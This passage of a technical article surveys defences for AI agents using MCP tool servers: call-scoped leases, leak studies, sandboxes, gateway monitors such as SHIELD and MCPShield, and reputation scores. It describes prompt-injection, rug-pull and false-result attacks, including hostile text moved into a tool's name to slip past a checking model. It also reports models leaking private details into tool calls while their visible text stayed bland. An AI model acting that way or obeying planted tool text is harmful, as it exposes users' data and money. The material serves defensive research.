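A server without a login has no user identity to check, so anyone with the handle can use the basket. Alexander recommends random handles that expire and have at least 128 bits of entropy, which is too many possibilities for anyone to guess. Neither measure stops someone from using a handle that leaks while it is still valid.

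The ownership check also does not stop a confused deputy. If planted text leads a user's agent to check out that user's basket, the login and the handle both belong to that user, so the check passes. The host would need a spending limit or an approval request to prevent the purchase.

### Leases for a single call

A token can remain valid after the program behind a server has changed. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with leases, which are short-lived permissions for one particular program to perform one limited operation, such as updating ticket T-17 in a company's support system. The leases rely on attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running.

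1. The host records the limits of the call: the tool, the ticket, the permitted values, and any other services that may take part.
2. A verifier examines evidence about the program that will handle the call and signs a dated result.
3. A lease issuer combines the user's authorization, the verifier's result and the limits into a lease that only this client can use.
4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease, the client's proof of identity, the age of the verifier's result and the details of the call. The tool runs only if everything matches.

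In simplified form, the gate enforces this rule, where ∧ means "and":

*call allowed ⇒ valid token ∧ expected program, recently checked ∧ call within limits*

The researchers simulated four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing a permission for a later step. They ran each ten times under five set-ups. Every harmless task succeeded in all five. The last column gives the time within which 95% of normal requests finished.

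| Set-up | Kinds of misuse blocked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | 0 of 6 | 12.20 ms |
| Program checked at connection only | 0 of 6 | 17.30 ms |
| Limits on tools, arguments and order | 5 of 6 | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived permission, no program check | 4 of 6 | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 6 of 6 | 15.34 ms |

Most of the protection in this test came from limits on the call, which need no attestation. A second test included more attacks on the program itself. The full design blocked all 190 attacks, but 30 succeeded when the researchers removed the program check. In those 30, an attacker had compromised or replaced the program.

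The check has to be very recent. When the gate accepted check results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attempt to change the program between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none. A check made when the user first connects therefore does little to protect against a change an hour later.

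Ding and colleagues devised the attacks themselves and simulated the attestation in their main tests, so the results show that the design can work but don't measure how well it would do against real attackers. The design also requires trust in the gate, which the provider or its hosting platform controls, so it suits an honest provider worried about a compromised program better than a user worried about the provider. It does not address prompt injection, and a hijacked agent could obtain a valid lease for a harmful call if the host's limits allowed that call.

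### What may leave in a call's arguments

Permission to use a tool does not determine what information the agent may send it. An assistant may need to know a user's income to help with a loan application, but it should not send that figure to a marketing service.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied how often models ignore this difference. They describe a piece of information *d* from source *s*, which the model puts in field *f* of a call to destination *r* for purpose *p*. A violation occurs when

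*d is in the context ∧ d appears in f ∧ not allowed(s, d, p, r, f)*

In the experiment, published in August 2026, five models prepared a call for a neutral product offer. The context included an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which belonged in the call. In most sessions, it also included a memo that presented these details as necessary, such as for an audit. The researchers varied how much pressure the memo applied and how strict the privacy instruction was, and counted a leak if any of the four values appeared in the call's arguments.

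| Privacy instruction to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details without authorization | 14 of 30 |
| The same ban, tied to this purpose and ranked above any memo | 8 of 30 |

Models leaked in 40 of the 90 sessions with a stated restriction. Leaks, with or without a restriction, included an average of 3.25 of the four details. Under the strictest instruction, two DeepSeek models leaked nothing in 12 sessions, while three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18.

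These figures do not reliably rank the models, because the researchers tested each model only once on each combination of pressure and instruction. They could extract arguments from only 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 24 responses, which makes its low count of five leaks hard to interpret. They captured every call locally, so no information reached an outside service.

The text the models wrote around the call did not always reveal the leak. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using any of the phrases the researchers associated with knowingly making an exception. A user who sees only "preparing your offer" would have no reason to object.

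In this study, the fields that prompted the extra details belonged to a trusted application. A third-party provider writes the input format for its tools, so it can add an optional field called "customer profile" and wait for models to fill it. A host can remove optional fields that the task does not need before showing the tool to the model.

Dong and colleagues also propose a monitor that compares each argument with a trusted record of where its value came from and where it may go, much like the label-based rules in the previous section. In a small check, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the three permitted ones. It recognises exact copies and conversions registered in advance, such as an income turned into a customer tier, but would miss a model's own paraphrase, such as "comfortably off".

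### What a local server may touch

A server on the user's machine normally runs with the same privileges as the client that started it. Without further limits, a tool for converting documents can read the user's photographs and login keys as well as the documents.

The security guide requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the complete command and get the user's approval before running it. The guide also recommends running the server in a sandbox with little access to files or the network, and letting the user grant more where needed. For example, a document converter might have access to one folder but not to the network. If its provider turned dishonest, the converter could still damage the documents in that folder, but it could not send them anywhere itself.

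A sandbox cannot stop a server from misusing access it needs for its job. The postmark-mcp package had to contact an email service, so a rule limiting it to that service would probably have let its blind copies through. A sandbox also does not restrict the agent's other tools, as the WhatsApp theft showed.

### Limiting combinations with the Rule of Two

Whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on which other tools the agent has. MCP's maintainers therefore treat Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out as a risk of the whole session.

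Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access private data, and send information or make changes, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the system needs another reliable check. The argument is that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection, so the design should assume that some attacks will succeed. An agent that reads strangers' messages and the user's private files, but cannot send or change anything, may give the user a false answer but can't post the files online.

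The rule still allows an agent to read untrusted text and take actions if it has no private data. Planted text could lead such an agent to publish a false notice on a company's website. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a stricter proposal by Tim Kellogg that covers this case. Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and the agent avoids using red and blue tools together.

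Both rules conflict with what people want from assistants. A mail assistant reads strangers' messages, has access to the user's private information and sends replies, so it has all three of Meta's properties even when only one server is connected. Splitting the work between two sessions helps only if the host controls what passes from one to the other.

A host also needs information about each tool's properties. In March 2026, five proposals for new MCP annotations were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Such labels would help a host detect a dangerous combination of tools from honest providers, but a dishonest provider could mislabel its tools as easily as it can today.

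### When a person must approve

Many of these designs leave the hardest cases to a person, and people tire of answering approval requests. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the user would see a harmful one about every 20 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

The available evidence on approval fatigue is indirect. Invariant Labs observed that many users choose to always allow a tool. The maintainers' post on annotations reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. The security guide warns that users abandon the process when a dialog lists too many scopes. These observations suggest that people avoid prompts, but none measures how often people approve a harmful call. Still, they give reason to doubt tests such as Prudentia's, in which the simulated user always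 decided correctly.

A host can prompt users for approval less often by making more actions safe without it. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. An agent in that mode cannot change a repository, so the host does not need approval for changes. It may still need approval before the agent reads private code, because another connected tool could send that code elsewhere.

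The July 2026 version also lets a server request confirmation from the user during a call, for example before it deletes data. This can prevent accidents when the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider can word the question misleadingly or skip it, so the host needs its own confirmation prompt for important actions.

The approval prompt also has to show what the user is approving, which the dialog in the WhatsApp demonstration did not. A better dialog would show the contact's name, if there is one, and the complete text. The monitor that Dong and colleagues propose also ties each approval to a fingerprint of the whole call, so changing the recipient or even one word afterwards invalidates the approval.

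## Monitoring providers while the agent runs

Permissions can stop a calendar server from reading the user's mail, but not from reporting a busy hour as free. To catch such errors, a monitor in the host or at a gateway has to examine results as they arrive. The monitor can see every message to and from the server, but it usually has no independent record of the correct answer.

### What a gateway can observe

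A gateway is a good place to monitor providers because the agent reaches its tool servers through it. Uber runs one for more than 800 servers and 5,000 tools, according to InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026). The gateway controls access, redacts sensitive data and filters responses. These tools connect agents to Uber's internal services, so Uber can presumably also inspect the machines behind them. If an outside provider ran the tools, Uber could inspect only the messages passing through the gateway.

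| What passes the gateway | What a monitor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Whether a description differs from the approved one | Whether the code does what the description says |
| Arguments | What information the agent sends to the provider | What the provider does with it |
| Results | Their size, format and values, and how they differ from earlier ones | Whether the values are true |
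| Timing | How long calls take and how often they fail | Why a call was slow or failed |

A gateway would probably have missed the postmark-mcp theft because the messages looked ordinary. A gateway may also lack information that the host has. If a tool call requests Thursday's events when the user wanted Friday's, the gateway can't detect the mistake unless the host passes on the user's request.

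A system can have a gateway and still leave tool results unexamined. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, lists the security company Lasso's gateway as separating agents from tools, but not as monitoring their behaviour.

A gateway's design can still affect how often attacks succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used gateways with as many as 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Four of the gateways showed the agent every tool at once, and three let it look up tools as needed. With GPT-5.4, the two designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded much less often when the agent had to look tools up. Nearly all of that difference came from attacks injected through tools. The likely reason is that the model never reads the descriptions of tools it does not look up.

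### Logging, detection and blocking

A log lets somebody investigate after an event. In its advice on logs, the NSA suggests storing fingerprints of results where feasible. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved result is the one the server sent, but an investigator looking for a false appointment needs the result itself. Saving results creates another copy of the user's private data.

A monitor can also act on what it detects. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes one that can allow, suppress or modify each action. For example, it might prompt the user to confirm a risky call or strip suspicious text from the call's arguments.

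A monitor that checks results can keep a false calendar entry out of the agent's context, but it can't stop a payment, because the money has already gone by the time the result arrives. To prevent the payment, a monitor has to check the call before the host sends it.

False alarms do more harm when the monitor stops the agent than when it only logs a warning. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. A security team might accept that false-alarm rate in a log it reviews later, but users would probably not accept an agent that stopped in about three of every ten harmless runs.

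### False results that contain no instructions

A tool's result can mislead an agent without containing an instruction, as when the calendar falsely listed all of Thursday as full. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) points out that defences against planted instructions do not apply to such results.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents accept such results. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a tool for running code. They changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer, for example by naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The last column of the table covers only questions a model had answered correctly without the tool.

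| Tool | False result used in the final answer | Same, where the model knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The middle column partly reflects reasonable behaviour, since people give agents a search tool to find things the model does not know. The last column is more worrying because there the false result replaced a correct answer. Newer and larger models did somewhat better but still failed often. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each used about half of the false search results.

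Some models' written reasoning included doubts about a result and even the correct value, but their answers still gave the user the false one without a warning. A host that can read this reasoning could raise an alert when such doubts appear, but a gateway normally has access only to the tool calls.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied data-analysis agents that received false tool results. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. This result would pass a check that the amount is positive and within the usual range. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, false results lowered the share of tasks completed correctly from 92–99% to 59–67%. The underlying tables were unchanged, so the agents could have found the right answer by looking at them again.

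### How SHIELD checks a result

SHIELD is a monitor that Rostamzadeh and colleagues published in August 2026 alongside their benchmark, TrustShiftProbe. It guards against servers that return accurate results at first and bad ones later. SHIELD has no record of the true answers, so it judges new results against the server's earlier ones. It runs up to three checks, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources.

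1. **Structure.** SHIELD looks for suspicious field names, an empty result where earlier ones had content, and blank fields that the server used to fill in. It also checks that the result covers the item the agent asked about. This takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.
2. **Consistency with earlier results.** SHIELD compares the numbers, fields, record count and timing with those from earlier in the session.
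3. **Plausibility.** SHIELD gives a language model the new result, an earlier one, the user's task and the name of the requested item. The model classifies the result as clean, suspicious or compromised.

If any check raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD withholds the result and gives the agent an error message instead.

The second check measures how far a number is from its usual range. In simplified form, SHIELD flags a value *x* if

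*|x − m| > k × (Q₃ − Q₁)*

Here *m* is a typical earlier value, and the middle half of earlier values fell between *Q₁* and *Q₃*. The multiplier *k* sets how unusual a number must be for SHIELD to flag it. Suppose a hotel server's earlier prices were typically $200, with the middle half between $180 and $220. If *k* were 3, SHIELD would flag any price more than $120 above or below $200. It would catch a false price of $400 but miss one of $260.

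A result can also differ from earlier ones for innocent reasons. During their long-running test of real tools, Chen and colleagues saw a file server's output change because somebody had renamed a folder on the test machine. SHIELD avoids some of these problems by building a new baseline in each session, but this leaves it only a few results to learn from.

### How well SHIELD worked

TrustShiftProbe has 360 tasks, 90 each in financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repository management. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the tasks and tested six models as agents. They left out sessions in which the agent never received a bad result. They counted an attack as successful if it affected the final answer as intended, and as failed if the agent answered correctly or told the user about the manipulation.

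Without SHIELD, attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. SHIELD reduced the average to 42.7%. How much SHIELD helped depended heavily on what the server did, as a selection of the nine kinds of attack shows. Figures marked "about" are simple averages of the six models' rates.

| What the server did | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
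|---|---|---|
| Withheld data | about 99% | about 99% |
| Returned genuine data about the wrong entity | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Left out privacy or safety information | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Reversed the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Changed values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Sought secrets, over several calls | about 24% | about 12% |
| Sought secrets, in one step | about 9% | about 7% |

False data succeeded far more often than attempts to extract secrets. The researchers attribute this to training that teaches models to resist commands in tool results but leaves them accepting the data in those results as true. Claude Opus 4.8 only partly fits this explanation. Poisoned descriptions redirected it in 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's combinations, while bad results succeeded against it 70.9% of the time in TrustShiftProbe. However, it also leaked secrets in 54.8% of sessions in the several-call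 version, more than any other model.

SHIELD worked best on web browsing, where the success rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8%, and on financial analysis, where it fell from 73.8% to 28.9%. On repository tasks the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Results about code repositories are long and have many fields, which, according to the researchers, makes omissions and small changes easier to hide and makes it harder to establish what is normal.

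The headline figures use only flags from the first two checks. The third check is meant to catch errors that the others miss, such as believable data about the wrong company. It might improve the weakest results, but the researchers do not report how much it adds.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results on average, with rates from 1.0% to 15.5% across the nine groups of tasks. The researchers call this low, but an agent makes many calls. The sessions in the test allowed up to 15. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in 15 honest calls would be

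*1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁵ ≈ 70%*

False alarms probably cluster on particular tools, so some sessions would have several and others none. Still, a host using SHIELD to block results would need a way to recover from a mistaken block, such as asking the user. The 7.7% figure also comes from the early part of each session, when the server was honest, so it does not measure how often SHIELD would flag an honest server whose data changed later for a good reason, such as a sudden fall in a share price.

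All four areas mainly involve looking things up. The test did not include payments or other irreversible actions, where a check on the result would come too late.

### What one source cannot restore

SHIELD often detected when a server withheld data, but the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time because the user got an error message instead of the answer they needed.

A better detector would not solve this problem. Suppose a calendar server returns an empty list for Thursday, either because the user is free or because the server has withheld a meeting. If the server's earlier replies were also the same in both cases, the monitor has identical evidence, so any rule based on that evidence alone must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. The monitor can flag that something may be missing, perhaps because Thursday is usually busy, but it cannot determine when the meeting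 is.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and say that restoring the data would take a second server or some other trusted source. They argue that SHIELD still helps by identifying the server responsible and quickly stopping the agent, which might otherwise keep retrying. The scoring doesn't count this, so the headline figure somewhat understates SHIELD's value. A simple average over the other eight kinds of attack falls from about 66% to about 36%.

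Genuine data about the wrong entity is a similar problem. If an agent asks for one company's revenue and receives another's under the requested name, the figure is real, the format is right and the fields are consistent. SHIELD can catch the error only if the number looks unusual, and the revenues of similar companies may not differ enough for that. To catch it reliably, a monitor would need another record of the requested company's revenue.

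### Whether early good behaviour lowers an agent's guard

The TrustShiftProbe paper claims that honest early results make an agent less suspicious of later ones. It says the same manipulation is far easier to refuse when it comes on the first call, and treats the 69.5% success rate as "direct evidence" that the honest early results lower the agent's suspicion.

The evidence does not support this claim, because the researchers report no run without the honest phase. A high success rate after good behaviour could mean that the good behaviour made the model more trusting, or that models accept false data from any tool. The benchmark's software can vary the length of the honest phase, but the researchers leave that experiment to future work.

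Other studies suggest that false results can mislead agents without an honest phase first. In the main experiment by Tao and Yin, the first suitable result was already false, and task success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Yang and colleagues describe no honest phase before their false search results, which agents used 68.0% of the time. That is close to the 69.5% in TrustShiftProbe, but the tasks, models and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. An honest phase may still make false results more likely to mislead agents. To test this, researchers would have to give the same models the same tasks and false results, with and without an honest phase.

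Returning accurate results at first can get a server through review, but it also gives SHIELD a baseline to compare later results with. If a server returned false results from the start, SHIELD would learn to treat them as normal.

### Evidence from the operating system

When a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can watch what the server does as well as what it returns. A monitor can record the server's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening files, starting other programs and using the network.

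King, Zhang and colleagues tested how much system calls add to attack detection in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). They recorded the tool definitions, agent transcripts and system calls from 4,047 agent sessions, some harmless and some with attacks, including attacks from modified copies of 31 real tool servers. They trained or prompted ten detectors to identify the attacks from the application's records, the system calls, or both.

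Accuracy here is the chance that a detector gives a random attack session a higher risk score than a random harmless one. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the ten detectors' average accuracy on three of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Definitions and transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
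| Planting a misleading reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, the transcript showed neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying, so a gateway would have had almost no evidence of it. The second attack relied mostly on wording and left little trace in the operating system. Combining evidence from the transcript and the operating system gave good results on all three attacks.

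The detectors performed worse on kinds of attack absent from training. One standard detector, XGBoost, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both kinds of evidence. The best detector, a fine-tuned small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), scored 0.922 using only system calls. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for ordinary servers, scored 0.572.

A detector can also learn patterns specific to the software around the agent. One detector relied on a count of temporary files, which the original software created in every session, so it did much worse when the researchers switched to different agent software that often created none.

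These detectors evaluate a session after it has ended, so they support investigation but do not block anything. They also cannot monitor activity inside a remote server, because its system calls happen on the provider's machine.

### Judging the call before it runs

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VISTA-Guard, which can refuse an action before it happens. The agent first tries a tool three times. VISTA-Guard records any mismatches, warnings and changed identifiers, then gives these to a language model with the details of the call the agent is about to make. The model rates the call as high or low risk.

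On tasks like those it had trained on, the best version accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones. The researchers combine the two error rates into one score:

*score = max(0, 100 − 2a − 1.5r)*

Here *a* is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and *r* is the percentage of normal calls rejected. The score was 84.2 on familiar kinds of task but only 56.9 on unfamiliar ones. If the two error rates were equal, a score of 56.9 would mean each was about 12%. An operator connecting an unfamiliar provider will probably get results closer to the lower score.

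VISTA-Guard suits payments and deletions better than SHIELD because it can refuse them before they happen. It helps less with a false fact in a calendar, because looking up the events is harmless and the harm comes from relying on the answer.

### Asking the model to verify

The simplest defence against false facts is to tell the model to verify what its tools return. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, this instruction reduced the use of false results for all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a search result as low-reliability also helped, though the host, not the provider, would have to assign the label.

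Checking a tool's result helps only if the new evidence is better than the old. Tao and Yin found that when only the first result was false, rerunning the task recovered many correct answers, even without an instruction to verify. When the tool kept returning false results, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Counting how often an agent double-checks can therefore overstate its safety.

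The same problem affects checks that compare an answer with its source. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which studies financial questions, describes a wrong value inside a plausible passage. The model's answer matches the passage, and repeated answers from that passage agree with one another, so only an independent source reveals the mistake.

### Independent second sources

Two sources are independent if an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Two weather servers from different companies may both resell one agency's forecasts, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. A host therefore needs to know where each provider gets its data, but the protocol's messages do not include this information.

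When sources disagree, a simple majority vote may be wrong. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* cites a standard result for independent sources of known accuracy: the best weight for each source is its log-odds. For a yes-or-no question and a source that is right with probability *p*, the weight is

*w = ln(p / (1 − p))*

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If two of the weaker sources both contradict the stronger one, their combined weight is about 1.69, so the host should still believe the stronger source.

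A host rarely knows how accurate its providers are. Some methods estimate accuracy from how often sources agree. But if several providers copy the same wrong data, they will agree with one another and appear more reliable than an honest provider that contradicts them.

Using a second source also has drawbacks, because another company learns what the user is asking about and its text may enter the context. The host can reduce the risk from that text by requesting a single value in a fixed format and comparing it in ordinary code, so that the model never reads the company's reply.

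Checking a provider's data against other sources works well for exchange rates, share prices and flight times, which several organisations publish. It rarely works for private records such as appointments, which often only the user can confirm.

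## Updating trust in a provider over time

In continuous evaluation, the host uses evidence from many calls to adjust what a provider may do. For example, if a calendar server has listed several busy hours as free, the host might keep reading its events but ask the user before sending any invitation based on them. The published methods range from checklists to running scores, and all of them depend on detecting when the provider misbehaves.

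### NIST's trust algorithm

In NIST's version of zero trust, the policy engine uses a trust algorithm to decide whether to grant each request. Rose and colleagues list five kinds of input: the request itself, records about who is asking, the state of their device, the requirements of the resource, and reports of current threats. They don't prescribe a formula, but they classify trust algorithms in two ways.

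An algorithm can grant access only if a request meets every condition on a fixed list, or it can weigh all the evidence into a score and compare that with a threshold the organisation sets for each resource. If the score is low, the engine can reduce access instead of refusing it, for instance by letting somebody read a file but not change it.

A trust algorithm can judge each request in isolation or take past requests into account. Judging requests in isolation is faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the permissions of a stolen account. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account opens more than 100, an algorithm that uses history can raise an alert, even though each request is legitimate on its own. NIST prefers algorithms that use history where the infrastructure allows it.

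A system can use both criteria and scores. Agentic-ZTA, Roy and colleagues' system of AI agents for judging access requests, refuses any request that fails its check of identity, certificates or known threats, so a long record of normal behaviour cannot make up for an invalid certificate. The system consults its other agents, such as the one that monitors activity logs, only if the request passes all three checks. It then combines all the assessments, including the first three, into a score and compares that with a threshold.

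Both designs rate the party asking for access. A host that wants to rate a tool provider has to apply the method to the party being accessed instead, and it has less evidence to use. NIST assumes that an organisation knows the state of its own devices and can observe all its network traffic, but a host sees only a remote provider's messages. NIST also warns of a tuning phase in which badly set thresholds block legitimate requests, and a host would face the same problem with each unfamiliar kind of tool.

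### Trial calls, a guard and a baseline in MCPShield

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method designed specifically for tool servers. A language model on the agent's side collects evidence before, during and after the calls.

1. Before the agent uses a server, the model reads each tool's definition and invents valid arguments for some trial calls, four per tool by default. None of them contains real user data.
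2. The model judges each trial result. It marks the trial as bad if the result contains malicious text or does not fit the tool's definition. MCPShield rejects the server if too many trials are bad. Otherwise the model looks at the definitions and results together and gives an overall verdict.
3. Real calls run inside a guard that permits only certain files and network addresses. The guard blocks everything else and records what the server does, and the model reviews actions that are within the limits but look suspicious.
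4. The first five real calls form a baseline. After every three further calls, the model compares recent behaviour with the baseline and rates the drift from 1 to 5. MCPShield rejects the server if the rating is too high.

The score in the second step is the share of trials judged bad:

*D = (1/N) Σ dᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of trials across all the server's tools, and *dᵢ* is 1 if the model judged trial *i* bad and 0 otherwise. The default limit is 0.5. Because the formula averages over the whole server, harmless tools can keep *D* below the limit even when one tool is hostile. If a server has ten tools with four trials each, and only the four trials of one tool are bad, *D* is 4/40, or 10%, far below the limit. Detecting the hostile tool then depends on the overall verdict.

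Nearly all drift is probably harmless. A new tool or network address, for example, can be innocent. Under the instructions for the fourth step, the model should therefore not treat a change alone as malicious, and should give high ratings only to behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

MCPShield marks its trial calls as trials, so a dishonest provider can easily recognise them. In the tests, one group of malicious servers carried out secret file operations and outgoing connections only during real calls. Trial calls can still expose hostile text that such a server returns, but only the guard can catch actions the server holds back until real calls.

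### How well MCPShield worked

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six models. The average share of servers that failed to cause harm rose from 10.05% without protection to 95.30% with MCPShield.

The share of harmless servers that MCPShield wrongly rejected varied much more between models. The table compares this share with the results on rug pulls, in which a server switched to malicious tools after several normal calls.

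| Model running the checks | Rug pulls stopped | Harmless servers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.25% | 2.35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.48% | 3.21% |
| Kimi K2 | 78.54% | 3.53% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 83.74% | 12.06% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.50% | 18.82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.19% | 29.41% |

Models that rejected more harmless servers did not reliably provide better protection. Gemini stopped slightly more rug pulls than Qwen while rejecting about a ninth as many harmless servers. However, the sample of harmless servers was small. The rejection rates for five of the six models are consistent with a sample of 17, so Qwen's rate of 29.41% corresponds to an average of five servers per run.

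Only the rug-pull test used the baseline comparison. Averaged over the six models, trial calls accounted for about 25 percentage points of the rug pulls stopped, the guard for 47 and the baseline comparison for 18. The guard contributed the most even against servers that turned hostile later, partly because it acts during the call. A server that turns hostile just after one comparison can make up to three calls before the next, which is more than enough to copy a mailbox.

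These shares don't establish how much protection a host would lose by leaving out a stage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, point out that Zhou and colleagues credited stages for decisions already made, without switching any stage off and rerunning the test. If the guard had been off, the baseline comparison might have caught some of the same servers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also warn against ranking MCPShield against other defences, since each team uses its own attacks and its own definition of a false alarm.

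The tests assume that the server runs on the user's side, where the guard can watch its files and connections. For a remote server, a host could still make trial calls and compare results, but could not see what happened on the provider's machine. Zhou and colleagues leave remote servers, and attackers who adapt to the defence, to future work. The trial calls also use roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary interaction, so the method makes more sense for a server the agent will use often.

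### Trust tiers in WebMCP-Phalanx

WebMCP-Phalanx uses three tiers instead of a continuous score. Lee and Chang designed it for tools that web pages offer to an agent. The browser gives each tool a label based on who registered it and whether its behaviour matches its declaration.

| Tier | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The registration is valid and the tool behaves as declared | The agent uses the tool directly |
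| Yellow | The registration is valid, but the tool says it changes things on the page | A second model, which cannot call tools, checks it first |
| Red | The registration is invalid, or the browser has seen a violation | The system quarantines or blocks the tool |

If a tool declared as read-only starts sending data out, the browser immediately changes its label to red. The new label appears in the tool's result and in later tool lists, so the agent can take it into account. However, the downgrade happens only after data has already been sent.

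The labels failed against an attacker with a valid origin. A shop's page may load another company's advertising script, which the browser treats as part of the shop's site. A compromised script can register its own tool and receive a valid credential just as the shop does, so the rule that turns a tool red for lacking a legitimate origin never applies. When Lee and Chang hid instructions in tool descriptions, 69 of 80 attacks succeeded with no defence and 71 of 80 with the labels alone. The difference is too small to mean much, but the labels clearly did not help.

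The second model read the descriptions and stopped all 80 of these attacks. An attacker who knew the model's instructions and could see which attempts worked then moved the hostile content into the tool's name and got 15 of 16 texts past the model, usually after one rewrite.

Another experiment shows that text the model has already read can still influence it after trust in the provider is lowered. A tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool after the move only reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 70%, because its text was still in the conversation. When the system also withdrew trust from that text, the rate fell to zero. A host that downgrades a calendar server should therefore withdraw trust from the events already in the context as well as block new calls.

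### Reputation as a running score

A tier discards most of a tool's record, since a tool with one good call and a tool with a thousand can both be rated green. Reputation scores take the number of calls into account. Most of the recent ones build on the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail presented at a conference on electronic commerce in 2002.

The method keeps two numbers, *a* for good evidence and *b* for bad. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, given the evidence so far. Its mean serves as the score:

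*T = a / (a + b)*

Starting with *a* = *b* = 1 treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which gives a score of 0.5. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, add two refinements that are common in this work. After each check, they update the numbers as follows:

- after a success, *a* becomes *γa* + 1 and *b* becomes *γb*
- after a failure, *a* becomes *γa* and *b* becomes *γb* + *ω*

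The fading factor *γ* is at most 1. A value below 1 reduces the weight of old evidence at every step, so recent behaviour counts for more. The penalty *ω* is at least 1 and makes the score fall faster than it rises. Each permission in this design has its own threshold, and the system recalculates the score at every step. An agent whose score falls loses its riskiest permissions first, much as in NIST's example of reduced access.

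Language models are poorly suited to calculating trust scores. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, limits the model to counting positive and negative events and noting where each occurred. Ordinary code then calculates the scores, which the agent can read but not change.

These systems rate other AI agents, not tool servers. An agent that negotiates or writes code in a team takes many actions that others can judge, while a server may return an appointment that nobody checks. The formula can be applied to either, but results from teams of agents do not show how well it would work for tool providers.

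### A worked example

Suppose a host applies the published update to a calendar server, with *a* = *b* = 1, no fading (*γ* = 1) and a penalty of 3. The server returns fifteen correct results and then a false one.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Fifteen successes | 16 | 1 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| A failure that the host detects | 16 | 4 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
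| The same failure, undetected and counted as a success | 17 | 1 | 17/18 = 0.94 |

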